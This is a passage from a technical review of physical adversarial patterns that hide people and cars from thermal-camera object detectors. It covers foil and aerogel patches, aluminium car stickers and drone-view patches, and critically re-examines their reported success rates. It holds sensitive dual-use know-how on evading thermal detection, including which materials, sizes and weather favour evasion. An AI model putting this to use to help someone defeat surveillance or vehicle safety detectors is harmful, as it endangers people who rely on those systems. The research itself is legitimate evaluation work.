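The group gives no success rate for hot days to support this explanation, and one can't be worked out from the outdoor average. If the coat worked no better than an ordinary one in hot air, hot weather in just 5% of the outdoor images would account for the whole drop from 80.1% to 76.9%. We can therefore infer from the average that most of the filming took place in weather that suited the coat, but almost nothing about how badly it fails in the heat.

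A later test used 1,200 images from each of three kinds of weather. The success rate was 78.1% in sunshine, 75.8% under cloud and 74.6% in fog. Zhu and colleagues attribute the result in fog to thermal imaging's ability to see through it, but at 3 to 7 metres there is little fog between the camera and the person. The differences are also too small to rank the three conditions, because neighbouring frames are so similar.

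The sunny result is more surprising because, according to the earlier heat balance, strong sun can erase or reverse the pattern. Wind may have preserved some of the contrast, and the shaded side of the body would have kept its contrast anyway. The pattern may also have reversed and still worked, as white patches did in some digital tests. The group reports the success rates without the air temperature, strength of the sun and grey values of the patches needed to choose between these explanations.

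Yong and colleagues report air temperatures of 18°C by day and 10°C at night, both of which suit an insulating patch. The AIP patch scored 87.7% outdoors and 94.7% indoors, but no temperature was reported for either. Cold packs should cope better with heat. Hu and colleagues say theirs stay at about 24°C for up to 10 hours, but they report no test on a hot day.

### Background

Chen and colleagues found by far the largest effect of background. They made three foil-and-tape patterns: one general, one computed for vegetation and one for urban scenes. They then repeated the two specialised designs on their electrically switched array.

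| Pattern | Indoors | Vegetation | Urban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foil, general | 94.5% | 82.4% | 52.8% |
| Foil, for vegetation | 93.3% | 91.2% | 31.0% |
| Foil, for urban scenes | 93.7% | 68.6% | 80.4% |
| Array, for vegetation | Not tested | 82.4% | 41.7% |
| Array, for urban scenes | Not tested | 68.6% | 56.3% |

Indoors, the choice of pattern made no difference. Outdoors, the vegetation pattern was 60 points less effective when worn in town. Chen and colleagues argue that leaves and branches fill an image with fine texture, that buildings fill it with straight edges, and that a pattern works when it disrupts the features the detector relies on in that setting. Their evidence for this is mainly maps showing which parts of the image influenced the detector.

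Heat from the surroundings could more simply explain part of the result. Foil in a street reflects warm walls and paving, and foil in a field may reflect cooler plants and more open sky, so all the patterns could have had less contrast in town. But this can't explain the whole result, because the urban pattern used the same materials as the vegetation pattern and reached 80.4% in town, compared with 31.0%. Unless the group filmed the two in very different conditions, the arrangement of the materials caused most of that difference.

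The trials seem to have used few images. The outdoor percentages for the specialised foil patterns match fractions such as 9 out of 29 and 37 out of 46. Those for the array match 42 and 35 out of 51 in vegetation, and 27 and 20 out of 48 in town. If these are the real counts, the urban pattern's advantage on the array is only seven images. The gap between the foil patterns in town is too large to dismiss, even with a few dozen images.

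The paper also overstates some gains. It reports a 28.4% improvement for the vegetation pattern over the general one in its own setting, but the measured rates differ by 8.8 percentage points. The abstract gives 91.55% as the best rate for switched patterns in complex environments, but no measured rate matches that. The closest is 91.2%, for a foil pattern that can't switch, and the array's best was 82.4%.

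With the array, the right specialised pattern for the setting scored 14 to 15 points higher than the wrong one. A wearer who switched between the two array patterns would average 69% over the two settings, 7 points more than one who left either pattern on all the time (about 62%). The general foil pattern averaged 68% without electronics. Swapping foil patterns by hand would have averaged 86%, so matching the pattern to the setting does seem worthwhile, but the array loses most of the benefit because its grid is coarser and its contrast weaker.

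The 2026 coat showed no such dependence on background. Zhu and colleagues report 76.3% on city roads, 77.2% on hillsides and 75.1% by rivers. Their program had pasted the coat into many road scenes, which may have made the pattern less specialised. The threshold probably matters too. A person whose score falls to 0.5 in town and 0.2 in a field counts as missed in both places at Zhu and colleagues' threshold of 0.7, but only in the field at Chen and colleagues' 0.3. At the lower threshold, results from the same images of the 2026 coat might also vary with background.

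## Trials with model cars and real cars at ground level

A car is rigid, so a sticker on its door keeps the shape and position that the program computed, whereas patterns on people lose much of their effect when clothing folds or the wearer's arms are crossed. The difficulty with cars is their own heat, which is uneven and changes with use.

After a drive, a car's bonnet, exhaust and tyres are hot, while its doors may be close to air temperature. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) lists engines, exhausts, tracks and sun-heated parts as the heat cues that reveal camouflaged vehicles. Film on the panels leaves the exhaust, wheels and windows uncovered, so a detector can still use them. Ordinary glass blocks long-wave infrared, so a thermal camera records the glass rather than the people behind it, and the windows form a regular shape that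 most cars share.

A car's outline also changes more than a person's as the camera moves round it. A saloon 4.6 metres long and 1.8 metres wide looks about two and a half times as wide from the side as from the front. According to Zhu and colleagues, earlier patterns for model cars worked only when the camera was level with the car and within about 30 degrees of one direction, and they had to be recomputed for every image. Their 2024 car stickers were meant to hide a real car from all directions with one fixed set.

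### How the program shaped the stickers

Zhu and colleagues began with a mesh, a surface made of many small flat faces, in the shape of a Mercedes-Benz A200L. They chose this car because one of them owned it. They photographed the real car with a thermal camera, unfolded the mesh onto a flat map and pasted the matching pieces of the photographs onto the roof, doors and other parts. They then folded the map back up to make a virtual car with the real car's warm and cool areas, which they could render from any direction.

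The map captures the car at one moment, with the engine running. A real door faintly reflects whatever is nearby, and the reflection shifts as the camera moves, but on the virtual car it stays where it was in the photograph.

The stickers come from a second kind of mesh, a smooth lump that the program can deform. The program casts the lump's shadow onto a plane and fills the shadow with the grey value of aluminium film. It can change the shape of the lump, the angle of the shadow and the shadow's position on the car. Five lumps give five stickers, spread over the doors, roof, bonnet and rear. The program then renders the car, runs the detector and reduces

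L = L_det + w₁L_norm + w₂L_edge + w₃L_chamfer + w₄L_Laplace

L_det is the detector's confidence that it has found an object. The other four terms keep the lump smooth, and the weights w₁ to w₄ set how much each one counts. L_norm averages 1 − cos θ over neighbouring faces, where θ is the angle between the directions they face. A 10-degree bend adds 0.015 and a 90-degree bend adds 1. L_edge increases with the length of the edges, L_chamfer with the shape's distance from a sphere, and L_Laplace with how far corners stick out from their neighbours. The program also moves a few control points instead of each corner separately, which prevents spikes that nobody could cut accurately. As in the clothing designs, it adds random variation during the search, here to each sticker's outline, position and shade.

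Zhu and colleagues argue that working in three dimensions gives the program more room to find a good solution. However, it doesn't make any new stickers possible, because even a complicated lump casts a shadow with a flat outline, which a program could adjust directly. The lumps may still make good outlines easier to find. Testing this would have required optimising flat outlines on the same car from the same views. The group instead compared its stickers with two older patch methods (discussed with the other re-tests), which differ in too many ways to isolate the benefit of the third dimension.

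### Results on the virtual car

Zhu and colleagues targeted Faster R-CNN, which they had trained further on 7,160 thermal street images. They rendered the car from all sides, with the camera between level with the car and directly overhead, at distances of 1 to 8 metres. At a threshold of 0.6, the detector missed the car with stickers in 96.3% of images. They then tested the same stickers against six other detectors.

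The last column of the table is calculated from their figures with the formula Long and colleagues use, which counts only the detections that the stickers removed.

| Detector | Plain car missed | Random stickers | Computed stickers | Detections removed by computed stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (target) | 2.1% | 18.3% | 96.3% | 96% |
| RetinaNet | 4.5% | 17.1% | 86.8% | 86% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 18.9% | 24.0% | 73.4% | 67% |
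| Libra R-CNN | 16.5% | 28.7% | 79.0% | 75% |
| SSD | 15.3% | 45.8% | 95.8% | 95% |
| YOLOv3 | 25.2% | 50.0% | 86.5% | 82% |
| Deformable DETR | 12.3% | 23.7% | 83.8% | 82% |

Correcting for missed plain cars matters most for Cascade R-CNN and YOLOv3, but even there the stickers removed at least two thirds of the detections. They transferred much better than the 2022 clothing did. Random stickers also greatly reduced detection by some detectors. YOLOv3 missed half the cars that carried them, so of its 86.5% miss rate, about 25 points occur even with a plain car, another 25 come from having any film on the car, and 37 come from the computed shapes.

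These six detectors may have been easy to fool. The paper mentions further training on thermal images only for Faster R-CNN. If the others were trained only on visible-light photographs, that would help explain why they missed so many plain cars, and a detector built for thermal cameras might be harder to fool with the stickers.

Almost all the percentages in the comparison match whole numbers out of 334. The angles and distances that Zhu and colleagues describe give 2,304 combinations, so they probably used a sample of these for most of the comparison. The 96.3% figure doesn't match a count out of 334 and may come from a different set of images than its controls. This hardly affects the conclusion, because the gap to the random stickers is 78 points.

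The averages also give steep views a lot of weight. Six of the 16 simulated pitch angles are 60 degrees or more, although those angles cover only 13% of a hemisphere's surface. The success rate was above 80% at most angles and distances, but it dipped at 2 metres and at horizontal angles of 0 and 180 degrees. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the training images made the detector stronger there. Images taken from a car on the road mostly show other cars from the front or back. If 0 and 180 degrees are the front and back views, the stickers were weakest in the views that matter most to a driver behind.

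### Model cars and real cars

For the first physical trial, Zhu and colleagues used three identical 1:24 Mercedes models. One carried scaled-down copies of the computed stickers, one carried randomly cut film, and one stayed plain. They warmed the models with hot water to imitate a running engine, then filmed them on a turntable from all horizontal angles and at elevations from level to directly overhead.

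They then applied the stickers to two real cars, one black and one white, on a sunny day at about 25°C. They tested each car with the computed stickers, with random stickers and with no stickers. They filmed in outdoor and underground car parks, with the camera on a tripod 1 to 2 metres high, and ran Faster R-CNN on 3,688 images.

| Test with Faster R-CNN | Plain | Random stickers | Computed stickers |
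|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual car | 2.1% | 18.3% | 96.3% |
| 1:24 models | 19.1% | 35.4% | 84.9% |
| Real cars, engines running | 0.7% | 6.2% | 91.5% |
| Real cars, engines off for an hour | 1.9% | 5.7% | 88.4% |

The real cars provide stronger evidence than the models, partly because the detector found nearly every plain car, so almost none of the 91.5% comes from cars it would have missed anyway. With the engines running, random film added less than 6 points, and the computed shapes added another 85. The images came from 30 videos of about two minutes each, at roughly one image per second. If the group divided the videos evenly, each combination of stickers and engine state had only five independent recordings. Even so, chance could not plausibly produce a gap of 85 points.

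The camouflage lost only about 5 points of effectiveness between simulation and the real test, while the fabric-and-foil garment lost 35. A rigid surface must account for some of this difference. The real test also covered a narrower range of views than the simulation, with no steep downward camera angles.

### What scale models distort

The detector missed a fifth of the plain model cars and a third of those covered in random film, far higher rates than for the real cars. The steep views on the turntable could partly explain the difference, but the detector missed only 2.1% of plain virtual cars in a simulation that covered the same angles.

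One likely cause is that heat spreads more evenly through a model car than through a real one. On a steel car panel, as calculated earlier, a temperature step fades over about 6 cm, which is tiny compared with the car. Many 1:24 models have a body of cast zinc alloy, which conducts heat about twice as well as steel. If the casting is 1.5 mm thick, the same formula gives about 13 cm, but the model is only 19 cm long. Such a model can't keep a hot bonnet and a cool boot. Hot water would warm it more or less evenly, making it look less like the cars in the training images. A plastic body would hold temperature differences better, but the model would still have no engine, exhaust or warm tyres to create them.

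Focus is another possible cause. To make a 1:24 model look as large as a real car at 5 metres, the camera has to be about 21 cm away. A camera with a 13 mm f/1.0 lens and 17-micrometre pixels, similar to the one that took the training images, keeps everything from about 3.3 to 10 metres sharp when focused at 5 metres. When it is focused at 21 cm, the sharp zone is less than 1 cm deep, so most of the model would be blurred. Moving the camera back would reduce the blur but make the car smaller in the image.

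A visible-light trial, where heat can't be the cause, had the same problem with plain models. *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?* (Di, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared a printed camouflage pattern on scale models with the same design on a real Peugeot 307. The table shows how often three detectors missed each vehicle.

| Detector | Plain model | Camouflaged model | Plain real car | Camouflaged real car |
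|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 31.6% | 19.8% | 3.9% | 17.0% |
| YOLOv8 | 39.7% | 47.3% | 4.7% | 10.5% |
| RT-DETR | 32.8% | 62.8% | 0.0% | 2.5% |

RT-DETR missed most of the camouflaged model cars but almost none of the camouflaged real cars. YOLOv5 detected the model cars more easily with camouflage than without it. Tests on scale models can therefore exaggerate, hide or even reverse a pattern's effect on real cars. In the thermal trial, the camouflage had less effect on the model cars than on the real ones.

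The collapse on the real Peugeot is a warning that thermal stickers may fail on a second car, though it doesn't show that they must. Di and colleagues used a pattern computed for a different car and against a different detector, YOLOv3. They had to stretch and sharpen it to fit the Peugeot, and they counted a car as missed only if its score fell below 0.25. They also noticed that bare windows, wheels and headlights helped the detectors. Zhu and colleagues tested their stickers on the same car and against the same detector they had computed them for, and used a threshold of 0.6, all of which favour a high success rate.

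### Limits of the real-car trial

Zhu and colleagues ran only Faster R-CNN on the images of real cars, so it is unknown how well the stickers transfer to other detectors on a real car. The abstract gives the 73% to 96% range for six other detectors directly after the real-car results, but that range comes from the virtual car.

The trial also provides little evidence about views from above. From 5 metres away, a camera 2 metres high looks down at the middle of the car by only about 15 degrees, and just three of the simulation's 16 pitch angles are that shallow. The roof is about 1.45 metres high, so a camera at 1 metre can't see the roof sticker at all, and one at 2 metres sees it nearly edge-on, at about a ninth of its real length. The stickers on the sides, bonnet and rear must therefore have produced most of the effect. Results for steep angles come only from the virtual car and the model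 cars, neither of which had a real roof reflecting real sky.

The lack of evidence about longer distances is a bigger gap for driver assistance, which Zhu and colleagues give as a reason for the research. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 28 metres to stop, assuming a one-second reaction time and firm braking. The simulation only went up to 8 metres, and the paper doesn't break down the real cars' success rates by distance. Large stickers should still be visible to a thermal camera at 28 metres, so they might work at that distance. But the aerogel coat stopped working well not far beyond the distances used in its own simulation.

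The success rate fell by only 3 points with the engines off, which is hard to explain. A thin steel door cools in minutes, so the film on it should have almost vanished from the thermal image in the underground car park. Most of the engine-off images may have come from the outdoor car park, where sun and sky maintain the contrast. The engine block also stays warm for hours and keeps heating the bonnet. In addition, a camera that rescales each image can make a small temperature difference look large. If the door is 2°C warmer than the walls, the film looks 1.4°C colder than the paint, which is about 45 of the 256 shades in a scene with a total range of 8°C. Separate results for the two car parks would help decide between these explanations, as would a test on a car that had stood underground overnight.

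The group didn't separate the results for the black car from those for the white one either. In sunshine the black car would have been hotter, so the film on it would have shown more clearly. The trial used one type of car on one warm day, so there are no results for rain, frost, or a van or lorry with much larger flat sides.

### Vehicle tests since 2024

Nobody seems to have published a second ground-level trial of passive thermal patterns on real cars. The closest work from 2025 and 2026 either was tested only digitally or used airborne cameras.

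*3D Gaussian Splatting Driven Multi-View Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation* (2025) offers a quicker way to build the virtual car. Gaussian splatting represents a scene as many small soft-edged blobs, which a program fits to a few hundred photographs taken from different directions. The researchers filmed a real vehicle with a thermal camera on a drone and reconstructed it this way, so they didn't need to find a mesh of the right car and paste photographs onto it. They then darkened parts of the reconstruction until detectors failed. They suggest aerogel for the dark areas but applied none to the vehicle. Aerogel would darken those areas only if the panel underneath were hot. For the thermal version, they give example images but no success rate.

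*MEC-Patch* reports success rates of 53.5% to 59.0% against five detectors in simulated snow, desert and city scenes, compared with at most 1.4% for random patches. The gap suggests that the arrangement matters in the simulation, but the rates depend on the flawed emission-only formula, so they can't replace a trial on a real car. Long and colleagues put printed boards on the roofs of real vehicles, to be viewed by cameras on drones rather than from ground level.

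Chen and colleagues argued in October 2026 that fixed patterns, including the car stickers, can't adapt when the thermal background changes. The car trial can't show how much this matters, because it took place entirely in car parks and the published rates combine the outdoor and underground images.

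## What is known about overhead infrared cameras

A camera on a drone mostly sees a car's roof and bonnet. Several groups have designed patterns for this view, but the evidence is limited and comes mostly from patterns drawn into images. Only one group seems to have flown a real thermal camera over full-size cars carrying a passive pattern, and it published no success rate for those flights.

### How the view from above differs

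Vehicles in aerial photographs are small, typically less than 20 by 20 pixels, according to Ogier Du Terrail and Jurie in *On The Use Of Deep Neural Networks*. VEDAI (Vehicle Detection in Aerial Imagery) is a widely used dataset of about 1,200 aerial scenes. Its images contain 5.5 vehicles on average, which together fill about 0.7% of the pixels (*Cross-Modality Attentive Feature Fusion for Object Detection in Multispectral Remote Sensing Imagery* (2021)). That is about 1,300 pixels per vehicle in the large version of the images and 330 in the small one.

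Drones fly lower than aircraft, but their thermal images still show little detail. With the 640-pixel camera and 13 mm lens described earlier, each pixel covers 13 cm at 100 metres, so a car 4.6 metres long and 1.8 metres wide measures 35 by 14 pixels. Pattern features would need to be at least 26 cm wide to guarantee that they fill a whole pixel.

A car's roof faces the sky, so low-emissivity film works well there on a clear night but has little effect under cloud. By the earlier radiation equation, film on a parked car at 15°C looks 25°C colder than the paint if the sky is effectively at −20°C, but only 3.5°C colder under low cloud at 10°C.

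By day, the sun heats both a car's roof and the road around it, so the car can look warmer or colder than its background. *The MONET Dataset* (2023) describes about 53,000 frames from a drone over rural land, and lists background heat, sudden camera movements and large changes in scale among the dataset's difficulties.

Cars seen from above can also point in any direction. An upright box around a car parked at 45 degrees must be 4.5 metres square, and the car fills only 40% of it. Many aerial detectors therefore draw rotated boxes that follow the vehicle's direction, so the angle affects whether a detection counts as correct. For a car of this size, a rotated box centred in the right place fails the usual 0.5 overlap requirement if its angle is wrong by more than about 34 degrees.

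### The aerogel patch and the aerial detector

The highest success rate against an aerial detector is 92.8%, from the 2023 study by Wei and colleagues. They put an aerogel patch on a vehicle and filmed it from different angles and distances. Rotated Cascade R-CNN, a two-stage detector with rotated boxes, missed the vehicle in 696 of 750 frames.

In their example images, the detector finds a second, unpatched vehicle in the same frame, so it worked on at least some of the footage. But they give no miss rate for the plain vehicle, and they didn't try aerogel in a random shape or position. At the ten frames per second they used for people, the sample would be only 75 seconds of video.

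Wei and colleagues call the target a vehicle. Zhu and colleagues, who ran the group's code while working on their own car stickers, call it a model car and say the patch is limited to level views within 30 degrees of one direction. If the video stayed within those limits, the test used an aerial detector on footage that was not shot from above. However, the aerogel group's trial with people had the same 30-degree limit, so the limit may not apply to the vehicle video.

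The aerogel looked dark on the model car, so something must have warmed the car, perhaps hot water or sunshine. The description of the test includes no temperatures, so it is hard to say which real cars and weather conditions the result would apply to.

### VEDAI's infrared band is near-infrared

Wei and colleagues cite VEDAI for detecting vehicles in aerial images. If their detector was trained on VEDAI's infrared images, it matters whether those images show heat or reflected light.

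Razakarivony and Jurie (2014) mention only "several spectral bands" in their summary of *Vehicle Detection in Aerial Imagery (VEDAI)*, without specifying the type of infrared. GREYC, the French laboratory that distributes the dataset, states in its terms of use that the images are modified versions of aerial photographs taken for the state of Utah in 2012. UGRC, Utah's mapping centre, describes those photographs as having four bands and a resolution of 12.5 cm. Utah County publishes the same pictures with the bands labelled as red, green, blue and near-infrared.

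*PACGNet* (2025), a study of aerial detection, also lists VEDAI as visible and near-infrared. The dataset's infrared images are therefore almost certainly near-infrared, even though many papers just call them "infrared". Researchers who work with both near-infrared and thermal images distinguish between them. For example, Merkle, Azimi and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Vehicle Segmentation in Very High Resolution Multispectral Aerial Images*, combined the two as separate sources of information about vehicles.

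In a near-infrared picture, a car looks the same whether its engine is hot or cold, so a detector trained on such pictures learns nothing about heat. Thermal video would differ from its training data, and it might be easier to defeat with a patch than a detector built for thermal cameras.

Wei and colleagues may have trained the detector further on thermal images, and its success with the plain vehicle suggests that its training images were not completely unlike the footage. VEDAI's use of near-infrared doesn't invalidate the 92.8% figure, but without a description of the training, the figure is weak evidence about thermal detectors on real drones.

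### A printed pattern that needs sunshine

*CDUPatch*, the 2025 design by Long and colleagues, uses one printed board to mislead visible and thermal cameras together. It relies on the uneven heating of dark and pale colours in the sun, which the group describes with the equation

T_surface = (αG/(εσ) + T_air⁴)^(1/4)

where α is the share of sunlight that the colour absorbs, G is the strength of the sunlight and T_air is the air temperature, in kelvin. ε and σ are the emissivity and the radiation constant, as before.

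The equation overestimates the heating because it leaves out cooling by the air. In 25°C air with 800 watts of sunlight per square metre, it gives a temperature of 112°C for a black board with an emissivity of 0.9 and 51°C for a white one. With the heat loss used earlier for windy conditions, 30 watts per square metre per degree, the boards would reach about 49°C and 30°C. A thermal camera could still easily detect that 19°C difference.

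The exaggeration doesn't affect the patterns, because Long and colleagues didn't compute them from the equation. They printed boards with many colours and photographed them with both kinds of camera. They then used the photographs to train a small network, the adapter, to predict a pixel's thermal grey value from its printed colour.

To design a patch, the program pastes the coloured version into a visible image and the predicted grey version into the matching thermal image. It then changes the colours to lower the detector's scores in both, producing a universal pattern. To prepare the pattern for different heights, the group cropped vehicles from existing images at several scales and collected more than 2,000 new image pairs, which they call MSDrone.

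At night, G is zero and the equation gives every colour the same temperature. A foam board stores very little heat, so the pattern should fade within minutes of sunset. Under heavy cloud, with perhaps 100 watts per square metre, the gap between black and white shrinks from 19°C to a little over 2°C. Some sunlight does get through cloud, as Long and colleagues say, but they trained the adapter under stable lighting, so its predicted grey values don't account for the weaker contrast.

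The group ran its digital tests mainly on DroneVehicle, a dataset of 28,439 pairs of visible and thermal drone images introduced in *Drone-based RGB-Infrared Cross-Modality Vehicle Detection via Uncertainty-Aware Learning* (2020). The thermal images have 640 by 512 pixels and show five types of vehicle, by day and by night (*DEPFusion* (2025)). The patch succeeded in 57.5% to 70.4% of cases, depending on the detector, compared with 2.4% to 11.2% for random patches. If the test included the night images, some of those successes came from a heat pattern that couldn't exist in the scene.

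The 63% to 73% success rate on LLVIP, a dataset of low-light images, has the same problem to a greater degree, because a lamp bright enough to see by barely warms a printed board.

The computed colours matter within the simulation. Against YOLOv5 on MSDrone, the full method succeeded in 73.8% of thermal tests, compared with 20.7% for a version without the adapter. Success also depended less on the detector's threshold than it did for the person patches, falling only from 75.6% to 64.0% when the threshold was lowered from 0.7 to 0.3. On DroneVehicle, the success rate was between 45% and 57% against detectors other than the one used to compute the patch.

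Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026), an independent group, have since repeated part of this work in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*. They computed a *CDUPatch* pattern against COMO, a detector that combines visible and thermal images. On DroneVehicle, the pattern succeeded in 54.5% of cases against COMO and in 51.6% and 56.6% against two other detectors. These rates are close to the original transfer results, so the digital effect seems real. The rates of 26% to 50% on VEDAI are much weaker evidence, because its near-infrared images can't show a pattern made of heat.

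The same paper proposes an attack with higher success rates, *CamoShift*, which cuts the vehicle out of the thermal image and pastes it back slightly to one side. No material on a car could do that, so its results aren't evidence about camouflage.

### The flights over real cars

In the rooftop trial, Long and colleagues used foam boards 1.2 metres square and filmed them with two DJI drones carrying visible and thermal cameras. In the published examples, both detectors miss the car from several directions and in different surroundings.

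Three patches reportedly worked at distances from 10 or 20 metres to 90 or 100 metres, whatever the camera's direction from the car. The angle between patch and camera had to stay below 50 to 60 degrees. If that angle was measured from straight above the board, the drone had to look down at least 30 to 40 degrees below horizontal, and the pattern would fail for a camera near the ground.

These limits are hard to use because the group doesn't define what counts as working. A patch that hid a car in nine frames out of ten and one that did so in six out of ten could be given the same range. The group also doesn't report frame counts, air temperatures or the strength of the sun. At 100 metres, the board would be only nine pixels wide on the camera described earlier, so it would be useful to know how often the detector missed a car at that distance with and without the board.

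The comparison that appears to supply the missing measurement probably includes digital results, although its caption places it in the real world. Plain boards in five colours succeeded against the thermal detector in 4.6% to 10.9% of cases, and the computed pattern succeeded in 75.6%. The computed pattern's two rates, 71.5% for visible and 75.6% for thermal, are identical to digital results for YOLOv5 on MSDrone at two different thresholds.

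The physical board also covered less of the vehicle than the digital patch did. Long and colleagues describe the 1.2 by 1.2 metre board as roughly 30% of the vehicle's area, the upper limit in the digital tests, but it would cover only 17% of a car measuring 4.6 by 1.8 metres. The digital success rate might therefore not carry over to the smaller board, even if the adapter predicted the thermal pattern perfectly.

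### A dartboard of materials

*MEC-Patch* uses differences in emissivity, rather than colour and sunshine, to create its thermal pattern. Its designers argue that a temperature-based pattern changes with light and wind. They divide a rounded patch into rings and sectors, like a dartboard, and fill each cell with one of 26 industrial materials. In the thermal image, a dark coated aluminium cell can look cold while a ceramic cell of similar colour looks hot.

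The program has to pick whole materials, so it can't improve the patch by small changes and uses a genetic algorithm instead. It starts with 60 random patches and scores each one for its effect on the detector, its visual resemblance to the background and its area. It keeps the best compromises, combines and mutates them, and repeats this for 80 generations. In each generation it draws five scenes, favoring those where the attack is weakest. The group says this raises the success rate by about 15 percentage points.

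The table gives digital success rates on DroneVehicle, each against the detector used to compute the patch.

| Detector | Random patch | *CDUPatch* | *MEC-Patch* |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 11.2% | 70.4% | 72.5% |
| YOLOv5 | 8.8% | 66.7% | 77.7% |
| YOLOv8 | 2.4% | 57.5% | 81.7% |
| YOLOv11 | 1.9% | Not tested | 73.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 8.3% | 63.2% | 64.1% |

The last two columns aren't directly comparable. Every *CDUPatch* figure in *MEC-Patch* matches the original paper to the decimal, so the group probably copied the results rather than retesting the patch. The two papers also define success differently. Long and colleagues count the drop in detected objects, while *MEC-Patch* counts any failure to predict the correct category, so a van that the detector labels as a truck may count as a success.

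Patches computed for other detectors succeeded in 36% to 41% of cases against YOLOv11, the newest detector tested, compared with 49% to 63% against the four older ones. The lower range is the better guide to success rates against recent camera systems.

The patch may cover up to 30% of the target's box. If the box is upright, that is 30% of a car parked parallel to the image edge but 74% of one parked at 45 degrees. The standard versions of these detectors draw upright boxes. A patch covering 10% of the area did little, but success passed 70% once the patch reached 30% and, on LLVIP, approached 100% at 50%.

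The group also tried a version that fitted grey values freely instead of using real materials, and the attack's success against YOLOv5 in thermal images fell from 76.8% to 17.4%. This doesn't show that the attack depends on the physics of emissivity, although the group takes it as proof. Free grey values include every shade the materials can produce, so the best free pattern should do at least as well in a digital test. The drop must come from the search or from some other difference between the two versions.

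In the simulated scenes, success was lower but steady, at 53.5% to 59.0%, compared with 15.2% to 21.4% for a competing design with a single computed shape. The emission-only formula partly explains the steadiness. On a real roof, the contrast would depend heavily on cloud, as in the parked-car example above.

Sunshine would cause a different error, because the formula gives all the cells one temperature. White ceramic and black rubber, with emissivities of about 0.85 and 0.90, therefore look nearly the same in its results. On a sunny roof the rubber could be almost 20°C hotter than the ceramic because black absorbs more sunlight, which is the effect *CDUPatch* uses. Neither the paper nor its supplement includes a physical trial that could show how much these errors matter.

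### How few real tests there are

The results so far fall into four kinds. The table also includes the small aluminium-covered Mercedes models that Zhu and colleagues filmed on a turntable, because the camera angles ranged from level to directly overhead.

| Kind of test | Pattern | Success rate | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn into drone images | *CDUPatch* | 57.5–70.4% | 2.4–11.2% |
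| Drawn into drone images | *MEC-Patch* | 64.1–81.7% | 1.9–11.2% |
| Simulated scenes | *MEC-Patch* | 53.5–59.0% | 0.4–1.4% |
| Scale model | Aerogel patch | 92.8% | None |
| Scale model | Aluminium stickers | 84.9% | 35.4% |
| Full-size cars, thermal drone | *CDUPatch* | Not given | Not given |

The sticker result is an average over all angles, so it doesn't show how well the stickers worked from directly above. The table leaves out the full-size cars with aluminium stickers because that trial had no overhead views.

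*Pattern Corruption-Assisted Physical Attacks Against Object Detection in UAV Remote Sensing* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2024) shouldn't count as a thermal drone trial, or be added to the last row, without clearer evidence that the group used a thermal camera. The survey of earlier work in *MEC-Patch* lists the paper's method, PC-PA, among infrared attacks and credits it with success against high-altitude cameras. But the 2024 paper's title and the opening of its abstract concern aerial detection in general and don't mention infrared.

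Not every attack in the published comparisons uses passive material. In *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors*, Hu and Shi (2023) put a cold pack behind a printed poster and developed the attack on datasets filmed from the ground. Its success rates of 21% to 32% as a baseline on DroneVehicle are therefore weak evidence of what insulation or film could do against overhead cameras.

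Better trials look feasible. *Adversarial Patch Attack on Multi-Scale Object Detection for UAV Remote Sensing Images* used visible-light footage filmed from 25 to 120 metres with a small consumer drone. *TrafficNight* offers aerial thermal images of vehicles at night, which researchers could use to train a suitable detector. An obvious test is aluminium film on a car roof on a clear night, when the contrast should in theory be strongest. Nobody seems to have published footage of this from a drone with a thermal camera.

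## What re-tests and defences show

Most success rates reported so far come from the groups that designed the patterns. Other groups have since re-tested several of these designs to compare them with their own, and usually found much lower rates. Some of the drop reflects real weaknesses in the older designs, and the rest comes from testing them on a different task from the original.

### How much the threshold matters

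Yong and colleagues re-tested three older designs on the pictures they had used to test their own. One was the 2023 unified patch for visible and thermal cameras, whose outline is a spline, a smooth curve through a few movable points. It hid the person about 95% of the time when the detector's threshold for reporting a person was 0.8, but only 10% of the time when the threshold was 0.6. In roughly 85% of the pictures, therefore, the person still scored between 0.6 and 0.8, and an operator using the lower threshold would have detected them.

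The AIP patches may have done worse partly because their search was shorter. The AIP program stops at any score below the threshold, whereas the Fourier program keeps searching for a score of 0.1. The re-run also allowed up to 1,000 rounds for each Fourier shape but only 100 for each AIP patch. A fairer comparison would give every design the same target score and computing time.

The Fourier patch also succeeds less often at lower thresholds. In physical tests at 20 metres, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 reduced its success rate from 98% to 25% after the wearer changed clothes, from 100% to 48% with the patch on the wearer's back, and from 74% to 12% with the wearer moving.

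Zhu and colleagues answer this objection in their 2026 clothing paper. They tested thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, and the computed coat beat the random one at all of them. They also argue that very low thresholds are unrealistic because they increase false detections, and that 0.6 or 0.7 is normal in this research. They cite the original YOLOv9 paper as typically using a threshold of 0.75. That may be a mix-up, since the YOLOv9 paper uses 0.75 as a requirement for box overlap.

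They are right that false alarms limit how low an operator can set the threshold, but this doesn't make 0.7 the right limit. By default, the standard software for YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 draws boxes down to a score of 0.25. Scores also aren't comparable between detectors, so a threshold of 0.3 in one may produce as many false alarms as 0.7 in another. It would be more useful to fix the number of false alarms and then count the misses, but neither group reports false alarms per hour. A camera running at 9 frames per second records about 260,000 frames in an eight-hour night, so a guard who tolerates one false alarm a night needs a strict threshold or software that waits for several detections in a row.

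AP gives some idea of how many missed people a lower threshold could recover. In digital tests, the Fourier shapes lowered YOLOv3's AP only from 1.00 to 0.91, even though they cut its confidence sharply. YOLOv3 still ranked most people above the false boxes, so a lower threshold would recover them without many extra false alarms, at least in these pictures. The shapes cut RetinaNet's AP to 0.30 and Faster R-CNN's to 0.21, so a lower threshold would help those detectors much less.

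### One design in three papers

AIP, the aerogel patch with a computed shape and position, is a useful case because two other groups compared their own designs with it.

| Digital test | Target | Detector | AIP | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2023 | People | YOLOv3 | 93.6% | Not tested |
| Car stickers, 2024 | Virtual car | Faster R-CNN | 15.0% | 18.3% |
| *AdvDyn*, 2026 | People | YOLOv5 | 23.7% | 5.4% |

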